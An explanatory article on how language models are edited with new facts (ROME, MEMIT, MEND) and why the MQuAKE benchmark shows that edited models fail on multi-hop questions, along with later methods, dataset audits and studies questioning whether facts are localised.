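# MQuAKE: why language models edited with a new fact fail on questions that depend on it

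## How a fact is edited in a language model, and how edits were judged before MQuAKE

Knowledge editing techniques aim to change a single fact in a trained language model while leaving the rest of its behaviour as it was. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced MQuAKE, a benchmark that tests whether an edited model also answers questions that depend on the new fact. They found that edited models mostly fail these questions, even when they can easily repeat the new fact. The failure matters beyond keeping models current, because the best-known editing methods grew out of a claim about where a network stores facts.

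Language models are edited because retraining them is expensive. Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, give the example of the marathon world record. Once another runner beats Eliud Kipchoge's time, a model that names Kipchoge as the record holder is wrong about that one fact and needs no other change. A thorough fix would be to correct every passage of training text that bears on the record and then retrain the model, but those passages are hard to find and retraining is far too expensive for one fact. Fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little more on sentences that state the new fact, is cheap, but in their experiments unconstrained fine-tuning reduced accuracy on the unchanged facts to almost zero. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, still give the cost of retraining as the reason for editing.

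### Facts, edits and chains

Researchers in this field write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson). An edit keeps the subject and the relation and replaces the object, here with Rishi Sunak.

To answer the question "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?", a model needs a second triple, (Boris Johnson, spouse, Carrie Johnson). This is a multi-hop question, which requires a chain of two or more facts where the object of each fact is the subject of the next. Boris Johnson links the two facts, but the question never names him. Such an unnamed link is usually called the bridge entity. After the edit the bridge entity is Rishi Sunak, so the answer should become Akshata Murty. No fact about marriage has to be edited. The model only has to combine the new fact with (Rishi Sunak, spouse, Akshata Murty), which it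 may well have learned in training.

This is a first-hop edit because it changes the fact that supplies the bridge entity. Changing who Boris Johnson is married to would be a second-hop edit, because the final answer would change but the bridge entity would stay the same.

### Causal tracing

Most later work builds on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first tried to find where a model recalls a fact, then changed the weights there. Methods that follow this order are called locate-then-edit methods.

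These models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it holds one vector for each token, called the hidden state. Each layer has two parts that add to the hidden state. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part, or MLP layer, computes its contribution for each token separately.

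Causal tracing measures how much a single hidden state contributes to the right answer. It involves running the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter records all the hidden states and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model loses much of the information about which building the prompt concerns, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
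3. In the third run the noise stays, but at one token and one layer the experimenter puts back the hidden state from the clean run. All later computation goes on as usual. The rise in the probability of "Seattle", compared with the corrupted run, is the effect of that one state.

Repeating the third run for every token and every layer gives a map of which hidden states matter. Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes correctly. The noise cut the mean probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring just one hidden state, at the last token of the subject and around layer 15, raised it by 8.7 percentage points. The strong effect at this early site was the new finding. States at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a strong effect, but that was expected, since the model computes its output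 from them.

They then restored the outputs of MLP layers and of attention separately, ten neighbouring layers at a time, because single outputs had next to no effect on their own. At the last subject token the MLP outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. In a further check they froze the MLP outputs at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring hidden states in the lowest layers then lost its effect, which suggests that those states matter because of what the MLP layers above do with them. (These are averages. For some prompts the decisive token comes earlier: for "Windows Media Player" it is "Windows".)

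From this the team hypothesized that MLP layers in the middle of the network store facts as key-value pairs. At the last token of the subject, these layers would take in a vector that encodes the subject (the key) and output a vector that encodes its properties (the value). Attention in higher layers would then copy the result to the end of the prompt. The team also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could hold a given fact equally well, and ROME relies on this conjecture when it writes into a single layer. Two years earlier, Zhu and colleagues had started from nearly the opposite view, that each fact is spread over a large number of weights.

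### The ROME update

An MLP layer has two weight matrices. The first, together with a nonlinear function, turns the hidden state into an intermediate vector, and ROME treats this vector as the key. The second matrix, W, multiplies the key and produces the value, which the layer adds to the hidden state. To write a new fact, ROME replaces W with a new matrix Ŵ:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

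The symbols are these:

- k\* is the key of the subject. ROME reads it off at the last token of the subject's name ("United Kingdom") and averages it over about 50 short random texts placed before the name.
- v\* is the value that the layer should now produce for that key. An optimiser searches for a vector which, in place of the layer's normal output at that token, makes the model predict the new object (Rishi Sunak). A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "United Kingdom is a" close to what it was, so that the subject does not turn into something else along the way.
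- C is a matrix that summarises which keys occur in ordinary text (their uncentred covariance), estimated from a sample of Wikipedia.
- Λ is a vector proportional to v\* − Wk\*, the gap between the value that the layer should produce and the one that it produces now.

The denominator of Λ is a single number, and it cancels when Ŵ multiplies k\*:

Ŵk\* = Wk\* + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* = Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*

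The new matrix maps the subject's key k\* exactly to the new value v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is small when k has little in common with k\* after weighting by C⁻¹. Among all matrices that map k\* to v\*, this one has the smallest squared error on the stored pairs. The edit is called "rank-one" because the change to the matrix is a column vector times a row vector.

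### MEMIT and the other methods

ROME writes one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues presented later in 2022 in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new key to map exactly to its value, whereas MEMIT only minimises the squared error over new and old key-value pairs together. With MEMIT, the new keys no longer map exactly to their values, but the problem can be solved directly for a whole batch of facts.

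MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers, because small changes in many places seem to harm a model less than a large change in one. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, causal tracing pointed to layers 3 to 8. MEMIT first computes the hidden state that the last subject token should have at layer 8 for the model to predict the new object. It then updates layer 3, aiming to close one sixth of the gap between the current hidden state and the desired one. After recomputing the activations, it aims to close one fifth of the remaining gap at layer 4, and so on up to layer 8, where it aims to close the rest.

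The two other methods in the MQuAKE experiment edit the model without first locating where the fact is stored. Constrained fine-tuning, from Zhu and colleagues, trains the model only on the changed facts and limits how much the weights can change. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND, which trains small auxiliary networks to turn the gradient of an ordinary fine-tuning step into a more targeted change of the weights.

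AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024; published in 2025) is a newer locate-then-edit method. It projects the update so that it has no effect on a large sample of keys for facts that should stay. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced its main editing scores and found it stable up to about 3,000 successive edits but worse after about 5,000.

### The older tests

Mitchell and colleagues set out three requirements for an edit, using the example of an earlier change of UK prime minister, from Theresa May to Boris Johnson. The edited model should give the new answer to the question used for the edit, "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" It should also give that answer to a rewording, such as "Who is the UK PM?" Its answers to unrelated questions, such as which team Messi plays for, should not change. Most papers call these requirements efficacy, generalisation and specificity.

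Meng and colleagues made the tests harder with CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts to write into a model. An edit counts as effective if the model afterwards gives the false object a higher probability than the true one. The specificity test uses closely related facts instead of random ones. For example, after an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should still place other Seattle sights in Seattle. The table gives their scores for single edits to GPT-J, in per cent.

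| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Every method gets the model to prefer the new object, but only ROME also does well in the other two columns. After 10,000 edits made one after another, however, ROME scored about 50% on all three measures, while MEMIT scored 98.9%, 88.6% and 73.7%. Fang and colleagues, and Suresh and Hariharan in 2026, scored AlphaEdit on the same three measures plus two for the quality of generated text.

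### Why good scores counted as evidence about location

Causal tracing identifies hidden states that matter for an answer, but this does not by itself show which weights store the fact. ROME was meant to provide that evidence by editing the weights. If the fact is stored in the matrix W of a middle layer, then rewriting W should change the fact under any wording and leave neighbouring facts alone, and by the CounterFact scores it did both. The ROME team also tried the edit at other layers and tokens. It worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, close to where causal tracing had found the strongest effects, and the team took the match as confirmation of where and how the model stores facts.

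Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, list many studies that argued this way, checking a claim about location by editing the place in question and watching the behaviour change. They object that an edit somewhere else might work equally well, and their experiments gave reason to doubt that causal tracing picks out the right layer to edit. Still, the inference was reasonable in 2022. Plain fine-tuning could also force a new answer, but it changed answers about neighbouring subjects too, and it is not obvious why ROME should avoid this if the weights it rewrites had no special connection with the fact.

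### What the tests left out

Under the three tests, an edit should change a model's answers to rewordings of the edited fact and leave all its other answers the same. But the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" also has to change, even though the question concerns a different relation. A model could pass all three tests perfectly and still answer "Carrie Johnson".

Some earlier work came close to the problem. Zhong and colleagues mention evaluations that included logically entailed facts. The ROME paper has a consistency score, which compares the wording of text generated about the subject with reference texts about things that share the new property. After an edit that made the physicist Pierre Curie's field medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote of Curie working with a "fellow physician", Joseph Lister, so the edit had affected more than the edited sentence. But similar vocabulary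 is a weak check, because a model can pass it and still get a particular consequence wrong. The same paper reports that edits work in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

The rewordings in CounterFact were also easy because, as Hase and colleagues note, they always keep the exact wording of the subject. The key at the last subject token should therefore stay close to k\*, as it must for ROME's new matrix to produce the new value. High scores on such prompts show that the edit works when the prompt names the subject and the object is the answer. In a multi-hop question with a first-hop edit, the model must instead use the new object, which the question doesn't name, as the subject of the next fact.

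## The MQuAKE experiment and the MeLLo alternative

Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE to test whether an edited model can answer questions that depend on the new fact. They drew chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, a public database of fact triples, using 37 kinds of relation and only fairly common entities. They kept a chain only if GPT-J could recall every unedited fact in it. So if an edited GPT-J gets a multi-hop question wrong, it can't be because it never learned one of the other facts.

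### The cases and the scores

Most of the dataset is a set of 9,218 cases with invented edits, each changing one to four facts. The experiments use 3,000 of these cases. A second set has 1,868 cases, each with one edit based on a fact that really changed between 2021 and 2023. GPT-3.5 wrote three wordings of the multi-hop question for every case.

One of the invented cases asks in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The real answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created the film and works for Pixar, which has its headquarters there. Two edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the headquarters of the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The edited model should now answer Beijing, because Watt worked for the university, a true fact that needs no edit.

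Zhong and colleagues use three scores:

- Edit-wise success is the share of edited facts that the model gives correctly when the experimenter asks for them directly.
- Instance-wise accuracy is the share of cases in which the model gets every fact of the new chain right, edited or unedited, when it answers about each one separately.
- Multi-hop accuracy is the share of cases in which the model correctly answers at least one of the three wordings of the multi-hop question.

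Multi-hop accuracy is a lenient score, since two of the three answers can be wrong.

### What happened to the edited models

The main experiment edits one case at a time and restores the original model before the next. Before editing, GPT-J had a multi-hop accuracy of 40.5%. This is the baseline for the edited models, because even the unedited GPT-J often fails to combine the facts in a chain when it knows all of them. After editing with ROME, the model recalled 88.3% of the edits, but its multi-hop accuracy was 7.4%. With MEMIT, it recalled 96.2% and its multi-hop accuracy was 7.0%. These numbers come from the 2024 revision of the paper, which uses a corrected subset of cases. The first version reported 43.4% before editing and 7.6% after ROME, so the correction hardly changed the result.

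Vicuna-7B, a chat model derived from LLaMA, showed the same pattern. Its results are a little harder to interpret because the filter was based on facts GPT-J could recall, and Vicuna can't recall all of them.

ROME and MEMIT did even worse on real changes than on false edits such as James Watt creating WALL-E, so the oddness of those edits is unlikely to explain the failures. With the real changes, GPT-J recalled nearly all the edits, but its multi-hop accuracy was close to zero. MEND kept noticeably more of its accuracy on this set, even though it assumes nothing about where the fact is stored.

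Writing the edits of many cases into a model at once lowered accuracy further. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DeepEdit*, found the same with a newer model, Llama-2-7B-chat. When edited with MEMIT, it correctly answered 7.9% of the questions after the edits of 100 cases and 4.2% after the edits of all 3,000.

### Are the edits "hard coded"?

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the editing methods leave the new facts "hard coded" in the model, which can repeat them but can't reason with them. Their breakdown by chain length complicates this conclusion.

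MQuAKE also tested the models with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out the intermediate steps before it answers. GPT-J edited with ROME then reached 37.3% on two-hop questions, nearly matching the unedited model's 39.5%. Once the model writes the statement it was edited to produce, that James Watt created WALL-E, it only has to answer an ordinary question about James Watt. The model can therefore reason with the new fact if it states it first, but the edit mostly fails to support direct answers, which require using the new object without writing it down.

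On three-hop questions, though, ROME reached only 10.0% even with chain-of-thought. Forgotten edits alone can't explain this. If the model recalled each edit with a probability of 88.3%, independently of the others, it would still recall all three 69% of the time. Longer chains give more chances for any kind of error. They also contain more edits, about 1.9 per case for three hops and 1.5 for two, by the counts for the corrected subset. ROME was designed to write one fact, and several changes to the same layer may interfere with each other. The breakdown doesn't separate these explanations, but "hard coded" is too strong for the two-hop cases and doesn't explain why the three-hop cases are so much worse.

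### MeLLo

Zhong and colleagues also proposed a method of their own, MeLLo, which leaves the model's weights alone. It keeps the edits in an outside memory as plain sentences, and a prompt with a few worked examples shows the model how to use them. The procedure is a loop:

1. The model writes the first sub-question of the multi-hop question.
2. It writes a tentative answer from its own knowledge.
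3. A retriever, which is a separate and much smaller model, finds the stored sentence that is closest in meaning to the sub-question.
4. The model judges whether that sentence contradicts its tentative answer. If it does, the model adopts the stored fact, and otherwise it keeps its own answer.
5. The model puts the result into the next sub-question, or gives the final answer if nothing is left to ask.

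One example is the question "What is the capital city of the country of citizenship of Ivanka Trump's spouse?", with an edit that makes Jared Kushner a citizen of Canada. The model first generates a subquestion about who Ivanka Trump's spouse is and answers Jared Kushner. The retriever always returns something, in this case a sentence about somebody else's marriage. That sentence doesn't contradict the answer, so the model keeps it. The next subquestion is about Kushner's citizenship, and the model's tentative answer is the United States. The retriever returns the edit, which contradicts that answer, so the model changes it to Canada. The last subquestion is about the capital of Canada, which gives the final answer, Ottawa.

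MeLLo scored 38.9% with GPT-J and 52.1% with GPT-3.5 when its memory held only the edits of the current case. The scores fell to 14.2% and 30.9% when the memory held the edits of all 3,000 cases. Worse retrieval explains part of the decline, since the share of cases in which MeLLo found every edit it needed fell from 88.1% to 59.7%. But GPT-J lost almost two thirds of its accuracy while retrieval fell by only a third, so retrieval is probably not the only cause. A larger memory also contains more irrelevant sentences that a weak model can mistake for contradictions.

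### What the comparison shows

MeLLo's 38.9% and ROME's 7.4% reflect more than where the new fact is stored, so they don't show that facts belong in a memory rather than in the weights. MeLLo splits the question into steps, while the ROME-edited model had to answer directly. Chain-of-thought prompting makes the comparison fairer, and with it ROME comes close to the unedited model on two-hop questions. MeLLo also runs on a model whose weights haven't been edited, so its advantage may partly reflect the damage that weight editing does to the rest of the model.

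An experiment by Wang and colleagues partly tests whether splitting questions helps on its own. They filled the memory only with edits irrelevant to the question, so the original answer stayed correct. GPT-3.5 scored 55.7% alone and 54.2% with MeLLo, so MeLLo's way of splitting questions did not help this model when there was nothing to update. The same may not be true of GPT-J, which is much weaker and may need the help.

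A more direct test would give a model edited with ROME the same sub-questions but no memory. Comparing its score with MeLLo's would show how much of MeLLo's lead comes from the memory.

### A later memory-based method

MeLLo's retriever compares whole sentences, so it can return an edit that is close in meaning to the question but about something else. *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025; the first author is a different Zhong) gives two examples. For the sub-question "Who is Twitter's CEO?" the retriever returned a stored claim that Steve Jobs runs CBS, although the memory also held an edit about Twitter. No edit concerned the origin of the film *Premam*, but for a question about it the retriever returned a claim that Carnatic music comes from Poland. The model then asked for the capital of Poland.

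Their own method, GWalk, stores the edits as triples. The model turns the question into a starting subject and a list of relations, for example "Karl Alvarez", "citizenship", "official language". GWalk then looks for a stored triple with that subject and the first relation. If it finds one, it uses the triple's object as the answer. Otherwise, the model answers from its own knowledge. The answer becomes the subject for the next relation. On a repaired version of the data, with the edits of all 3,000 cases in memory, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7% with GWalk and 23.1% with MeLLo. Vicuna-7B scored 66.3% with GWalk and 6.8% with MeLLo.

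GWalk suits MQuAKE well because every question there is a chain of triples. GWalk's designers point out that it is unclear how such methods would handle a question like which Marvel actor has the same initial for both names. Chained methods are also vulnerable to early errors, which make the later steps wrong too. Guo, Sun and colleagues set out to reduce this problem in *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering*.

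### Errors in the dataset

Wang and colleagues noticed that the edits in one case can make the expected answer to another case wrong. They found 998 such cases among the 3,000 and removed them, leaving a set called MQuAKE-2002.

Zhong, Lu and colleagues give an example of this. In one case, the question is who created the official language of the city where the Finnish politician Matti Vanhanen worked. The edit changes the official language of Helsinki to Black Speech, so the answer becomes J. R. R. Tolkien. In another case, the question is who created the official language of the city where the company Housemarque has its headquarters, which is also Helsinki. Here the edit changes the creator of Finnish to William Shakespeare, so the expected answer is Shakespeare. When both edits are applied, the right answer to the second question is Tolkien, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

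The audit's headline is that "up to 33% or 76%" of MQuAKE is corrupt. The two percentages count different things:

- The 33% are the same 998 of 3,000 cases. They conflict with other cases when all 3,000 are edited at once. With 100 cases edited, only 14 of those 100 conflict.
- The 76% concern the real-change set. If 100 of its 1,868 cases are edited, the new facts also alter the correct answers to 1,421 of the cases that count as unedited. The original experiments never scored unedited cases, so this error did not affect them.

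Neither kind of conflict can affect the main MQuAKE result, because those runs edit one case at a time. The conflicts do affect scores when 1,000 or 3,000 cases are edited at once. They lower the best methods' scores most, because a method that follows the stored edits faithfully will answer Tolkien and be marked wrong. With all 3,000 cases edited, GWalk on Llama-3.1-8B scored 39.6% on the original data and 71.4% after the auditors removed the conflicts between edited cases. With 1,000 cases edited, MeLLo's score on Vicuna-7B barely changed (14.4% and 14.6%).

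Another error does reach the single-case runs. In 672 of the 3,000 cases, all three wordings leave out a link of the chain. One case is about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but the questions only ask for Mohler's own religion. An edit to his employer then has no bearing on the question as worded, and a model that answers it sensibly gets no credit. (The auditors counted these cases by searching for synonyms of each relation, so the number is approximate.)

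The figures of 40.5% and 7.4% come from a corrected subset that the MQuAKE team released in 2024. It removes the conflicts between edited cases but still contains 633 questions with a missing link. In the worst case, GPT-J answered all 633 correctly before editing and none afterwards. Without them, its accuracy would be about 25% before editing and 9% after ROME, a smaller gap but still a loss of more than half its accuracy.

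Several later papers used the uncorrected subset. *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing* (2024), *Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing* (2024) and *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) report 1,000 cases for each chain length, which matches the original subset. The corrected one has 1,135, 1,136 and 729. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) uses 599 two-hop cases, the same as the number of single-edit two-hop cases in the corrected subset (the original has 513). The conflicts matter little for *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024), since its main experiments edit one case at a time.

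### RippleEdits

A second benchmark from 2023 makes it unlikely that the failure is an artefact of MQuAKE's questions. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built RippleEdits with hand-written question templates. It covers recently added facts, random facts and facts about popular subjects, and it tests six things. Suppose the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling:

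- Logical generalisation: the new sibling should also have Prince as a sibling.
- Compositionality I: the model should be able to name the profession of Prince's sibling. This is a first-hop edit.
- Compositionality II: the model should be able to name the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. This is a second-hop edit.
- Subject aliasing: the edit should also hold for "Prince Roger Nelson".
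- Preservation: Prince's other siblings should remain.
- Relation specificity: Prince's mother should stay the same.

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and test questions that the model could answer beforehand. Even so, the weight-editing methods' average accuracy was between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts. Accuracy on aliases was high, at least 86.8% in every setting. Accuracy on logical generalisation varied widely. For ROME on GPT-J, it was 53.8% on random facts and 5.5% on popular subjects, which have many more facts connected to them.

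They compared these methods with a simple baseline that changes no weights. Its prompt starts with "Imagine that" and the new fact, then asks the question. On average this beat ROME by more than 10 points with GPT-NeoX and by 29 with LLaMA. Zhong, Lu and colleagues later ran the two composition tests on Llama-2-7B-chat, one edit at a time. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Facts and edited hop | ROME | Fact in the prompt | MeLLo | GWalk |
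| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Popular, first hop | 37.4 | 85.1 | 45.1 | 85.7 |
| Popular, second hop | 16.2 | 67.6 | 77.1 | 81.8 |
| Recent, first hop | 47.8 | 74.8 | 50.2 | 80.9 |
| Recent, second hop | 50.0 | 85.0 | 80.0 | 87.6 |
| Random, first hop | 35.5 | 73.8 | 40.2 | 76.1 |
| Random, second hop | 49.5 | 80.3 | 68.3 | 82.9 |

For a single edit, stating the fact in the prompt works nearly as well as GWalk and usually better than MeLLo. But when Zhong, Lu and colleagues put thousands of edits into one prompt, the models ran out of memory.

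For each of three models, Cohen and colleagues also sorted 200 failures after ROME edits by what the model answered. The models gave the old answer in only 20% to 27% of these cases. In the rest, they declined to answer, gave a wrong object or produced unrelated text. So the edit usually changes how the model handles the dependent question, but it seldom leads to the right answer.

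## Tests of whether facts sit where the edits are made

Researchers took ROME's success as evidence that the edited weights had stored the fact. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, write that much interpretability research uses the same reasoning, inferring from a successful edit where a fact, or a behaviour such as refusing a request, is located in the model.

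MQuAKE gives a reason to doubt it. If ROME had really replaced the stored fact, the edited model should combine the new fact with its other knowledge about as often as it combined the old one. Instead, multi-hop accuracy fell to less than a fifth of its earlier level. At least three explanations fit this result:

- ROME edits the wrong place. The model keeps the fact elsewhere, and the edit merely overrides the answer to a direct question.
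- ROME edits the right place but writes the fact in the wrong way. The new value makes the model output "Rishi Sunak" but lacks something that the model needs to use Sunak as the subject of the next fact.
- Several places hold the fact and ROME changes only some of them. A multi-hop question may then draw on a copy in which Boris Johnson is still prime minister.

MQuAKE's results can't distinguish between these explanations, because all three predict a correct answer to the direct question and failures on the questions that depend on it. Separating them requires experiments that change where the edit is made or examine more closely what it wrote into the model.

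### Tracing effects and edit success

The ROME team compared causal tracing with editing by averaging each over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared them fact by fact, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and recorded how much of the lost probability came back. They also ran ROME at each of nine layers. They scored each edit by the rise in the new object's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

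Many facts had strong tracing effects outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. ROME could still change the model's answers about these facts. Its average score was 99% at layer 6, the default for GPT-J, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

If edits work best where the model stores the fact, a stronger tracing effect at a layer should go with a more successful edit there. The correlation between the two was close to zero at most layers. At layer 6 it was −0.13, meaning that edits tended to be slightly less successful when the tracing effect was stronger. In a regression, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

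ROME's scores were near the maximum at every layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures at that one layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But the finding also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for scores based on rewordings and neighbouring subjects. Across all the combinations of editing method and task tested, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Tracing added at most 3.2 points, although an average of 41.5% was left to explain.

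Perhaps tracing is a better guide to some other kind of edit. Hase and colleagues tried four, illustrated here with the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in":

- Tracing Reversal makes the model give the answer that it gives when noise hides the subject.
- Fact Erasure lowers the probability of "Spain".
- Fact Amplification raises the probability of "Spain" further.
- Fact Forcing adds noise to the subject, as causal tracing does, and makes the model answer "Spain" anyway.

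Only Fact Forcing gave a notable positive result. With fine-tuning, tracing explained an additional 3% of the variance, about twice as much as in the other experiments. The effect is statistically significant but small, and Fact Forcing has little practical use. Even for Fact Forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

Hase and colleagues still defend causal tracing as a way to study models. In their view, it measures where hidden states carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, which is a different question from where changing the weights would best alter the answer. They credit it with revealing the role of the last subject token. They also suggest why edits succeed far from the tracing peak: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Hidden states accumulate information from layer to layer, so a large enough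 change at one layer might override what several others contribute. They leave this as a hypothesis, which is surprising because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model.

Later work mostly agrees that causal tracing is a poor way to choose a layer. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, searched three models for the best layer for each fact and compared the results with editing one fixed layer. In most of their comparisons, the fixed layer came within three points of the best layer for each fact. One of the largest gaps was for GPT-2 XL on the WikiBio dataset, where the best layer for each fact gave 89.0%, the fixed layer 82.6%, and the layer chosen by causal tracing 68.9%. The best layer to edit therefore seems to depend much more on the model than on the fact.

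Tracing works better as a rough guide to the region. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied models that fill in masked tokens from the text on both sides instead of predicting the next token. Tracing and editing both pointed to early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token. The two ranges of layers overlapped but didn't match exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers to edit by trying them out.

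### Edits at random places

Wang and Veitch tested the inference on truthfulness, using Alpaca-7B and questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. The model's attention layers contain 1,024 units called heads. An earlier method, Inference-Time Intervention, trains a small classifier called a probe on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones. It then picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and adds a fixed vector to the output of each while the model generates text.

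With this method, editing the 16 probed heads made the model much more truthful than editing 16 random heads, which often had no noticeable effect. Even this control may not support the inference, because the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the vectors, so it may pick heads where its own kind of edit works well.

To rule this out, Wang and Veitch looked for the best edit at any given set of heads. They trained the edit to make truthful answers more likely than untruthful ones, while letting it act only through the chosen heads. At the 16 probed heads, the edit worked about as well as one trained without restricting it to particular heads. At 16 random heads, it often worked just as well. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 of them also matched the unrestricted training, although none of the 5 had an accurate probe. The probed heads kept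 only a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which depend on the probabilities of fixed answers and not on what the model writes.

The experiment shows that even a comparison with random places can mislead if the edit is far from the best one possible. The match between tracing and editing in the ROME paper could therefore partly reflect where a ROME update works well. The experiment doesn't show that facts have no location. Truthfulness is a general tendency and may be spread more widely than a single fact, and the edits changed attention heads, whereas ROME changes an MLP layer.

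### What the edit writes

An edit may also be made in a suitable place but store the wrong thing there. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with negated prompts in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*. One edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but not when the prompt ends in "is not".

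They applied nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, to two models and made 2,000 edits for each dataset. They also asked the edited models whether a statement such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true. The table gives the lowest and highest scores, in per cent, among the nine methods for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first two columns give the share of answers that exactly match the new object. The MQuAKE row uses single facts from that dataset, not multi-hop questions.

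| Dataset | New object after plain prompt | New object after negated prompt | Statement judged true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-CounterFact | 95.6–98.4 | 66.9–76.7 | 46.1–76.5 |
| ZsRE | 93.6–96.4 | 83.0–88.6 | 60.0–70.9 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.1–78.3 | 4.2–8.2 | 45.8–65.8 |
| MQuAKE | 77.9–96.7 | 52.4–64.9 | 16.3–34.2 |

On three of the datasets, the models usually gave the new object after a negated prompt too. On Wiki-Counterfact they rarely did, which doesn't fit Liu and colleagues' statement that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. In a reversed experiment, the researchers edited the models with negated sentences such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". On Multi-CounterFact, the models still completed the plain prompt with the new object in 76% to 86% of cases.

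Liu and colleagues argue that editing creates a shortcut. The optimiser looks for a value that makes the model output "English" after "Darrieux", but its objective doesn't specify when the model should not output it. The easiest solution may be a direct link from "Darrieux" to "English" that largely ignores the words in between. They compare this to adversarial attacks on image classifiers, in which a tiny change to a picture of a panda makes the classifier output "gibbon" although the picture still looks like a panda.

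This is plausible because, in Llama, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the state at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows. The edit therefore inserts the same value in both cases, and later computation has to account for the "not". The same would be true of a fact learned in training, so an edited fact is defective only if later layers handle it worse than an ordinary one.

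The negation test can't establish this, because Liu and colleagues don't report how often the unedited models complete a negated prompt with the old object. If an unedited Llama often writes "French" after "is not", part of the failure comes from how it handles negation. The 2,000 edits may also have damaged the model more generally. The true-or-false test is better controlled, because it excludes statements that the model judged true both before and after editing. It is also closer to a multi-hop question, because the model has to use the new fact to produce a different answer. Accuracy was lowest on the MQuAKE facts, at 16% to 34%. Both tests use models edited only in the usual layers, so they can't show whether the same update would work better in other layers.

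### Replies from work on unlearning

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) make the best defence of localisation in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, though they accept much of the criticism. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, and found that edits based on it often did no better than training the whole model. They argue that because tracing measures only effects on the output, it tends to find the parts of the model that extract a fact and turn it into an answer. They instead looked for the MLP layers that first add the fact to the subject's hidden state.

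One of Guo and colleagues' datasets pairs 1,567 athletes with three sports. Because there are so few possible answers, they could train probes to read an athlete's sport from the hidden states. They chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly, the lookup layers, and fine-tuned only those to change the sports of selected athletes. In multiple-choice questions, these models gave the new sport more often than models edited elsewhere, by a margin of more than 40%. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the selected athletes and tested them on the other half. After edits guided by causal tracing, the models recovered up to 63% of the old answers, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

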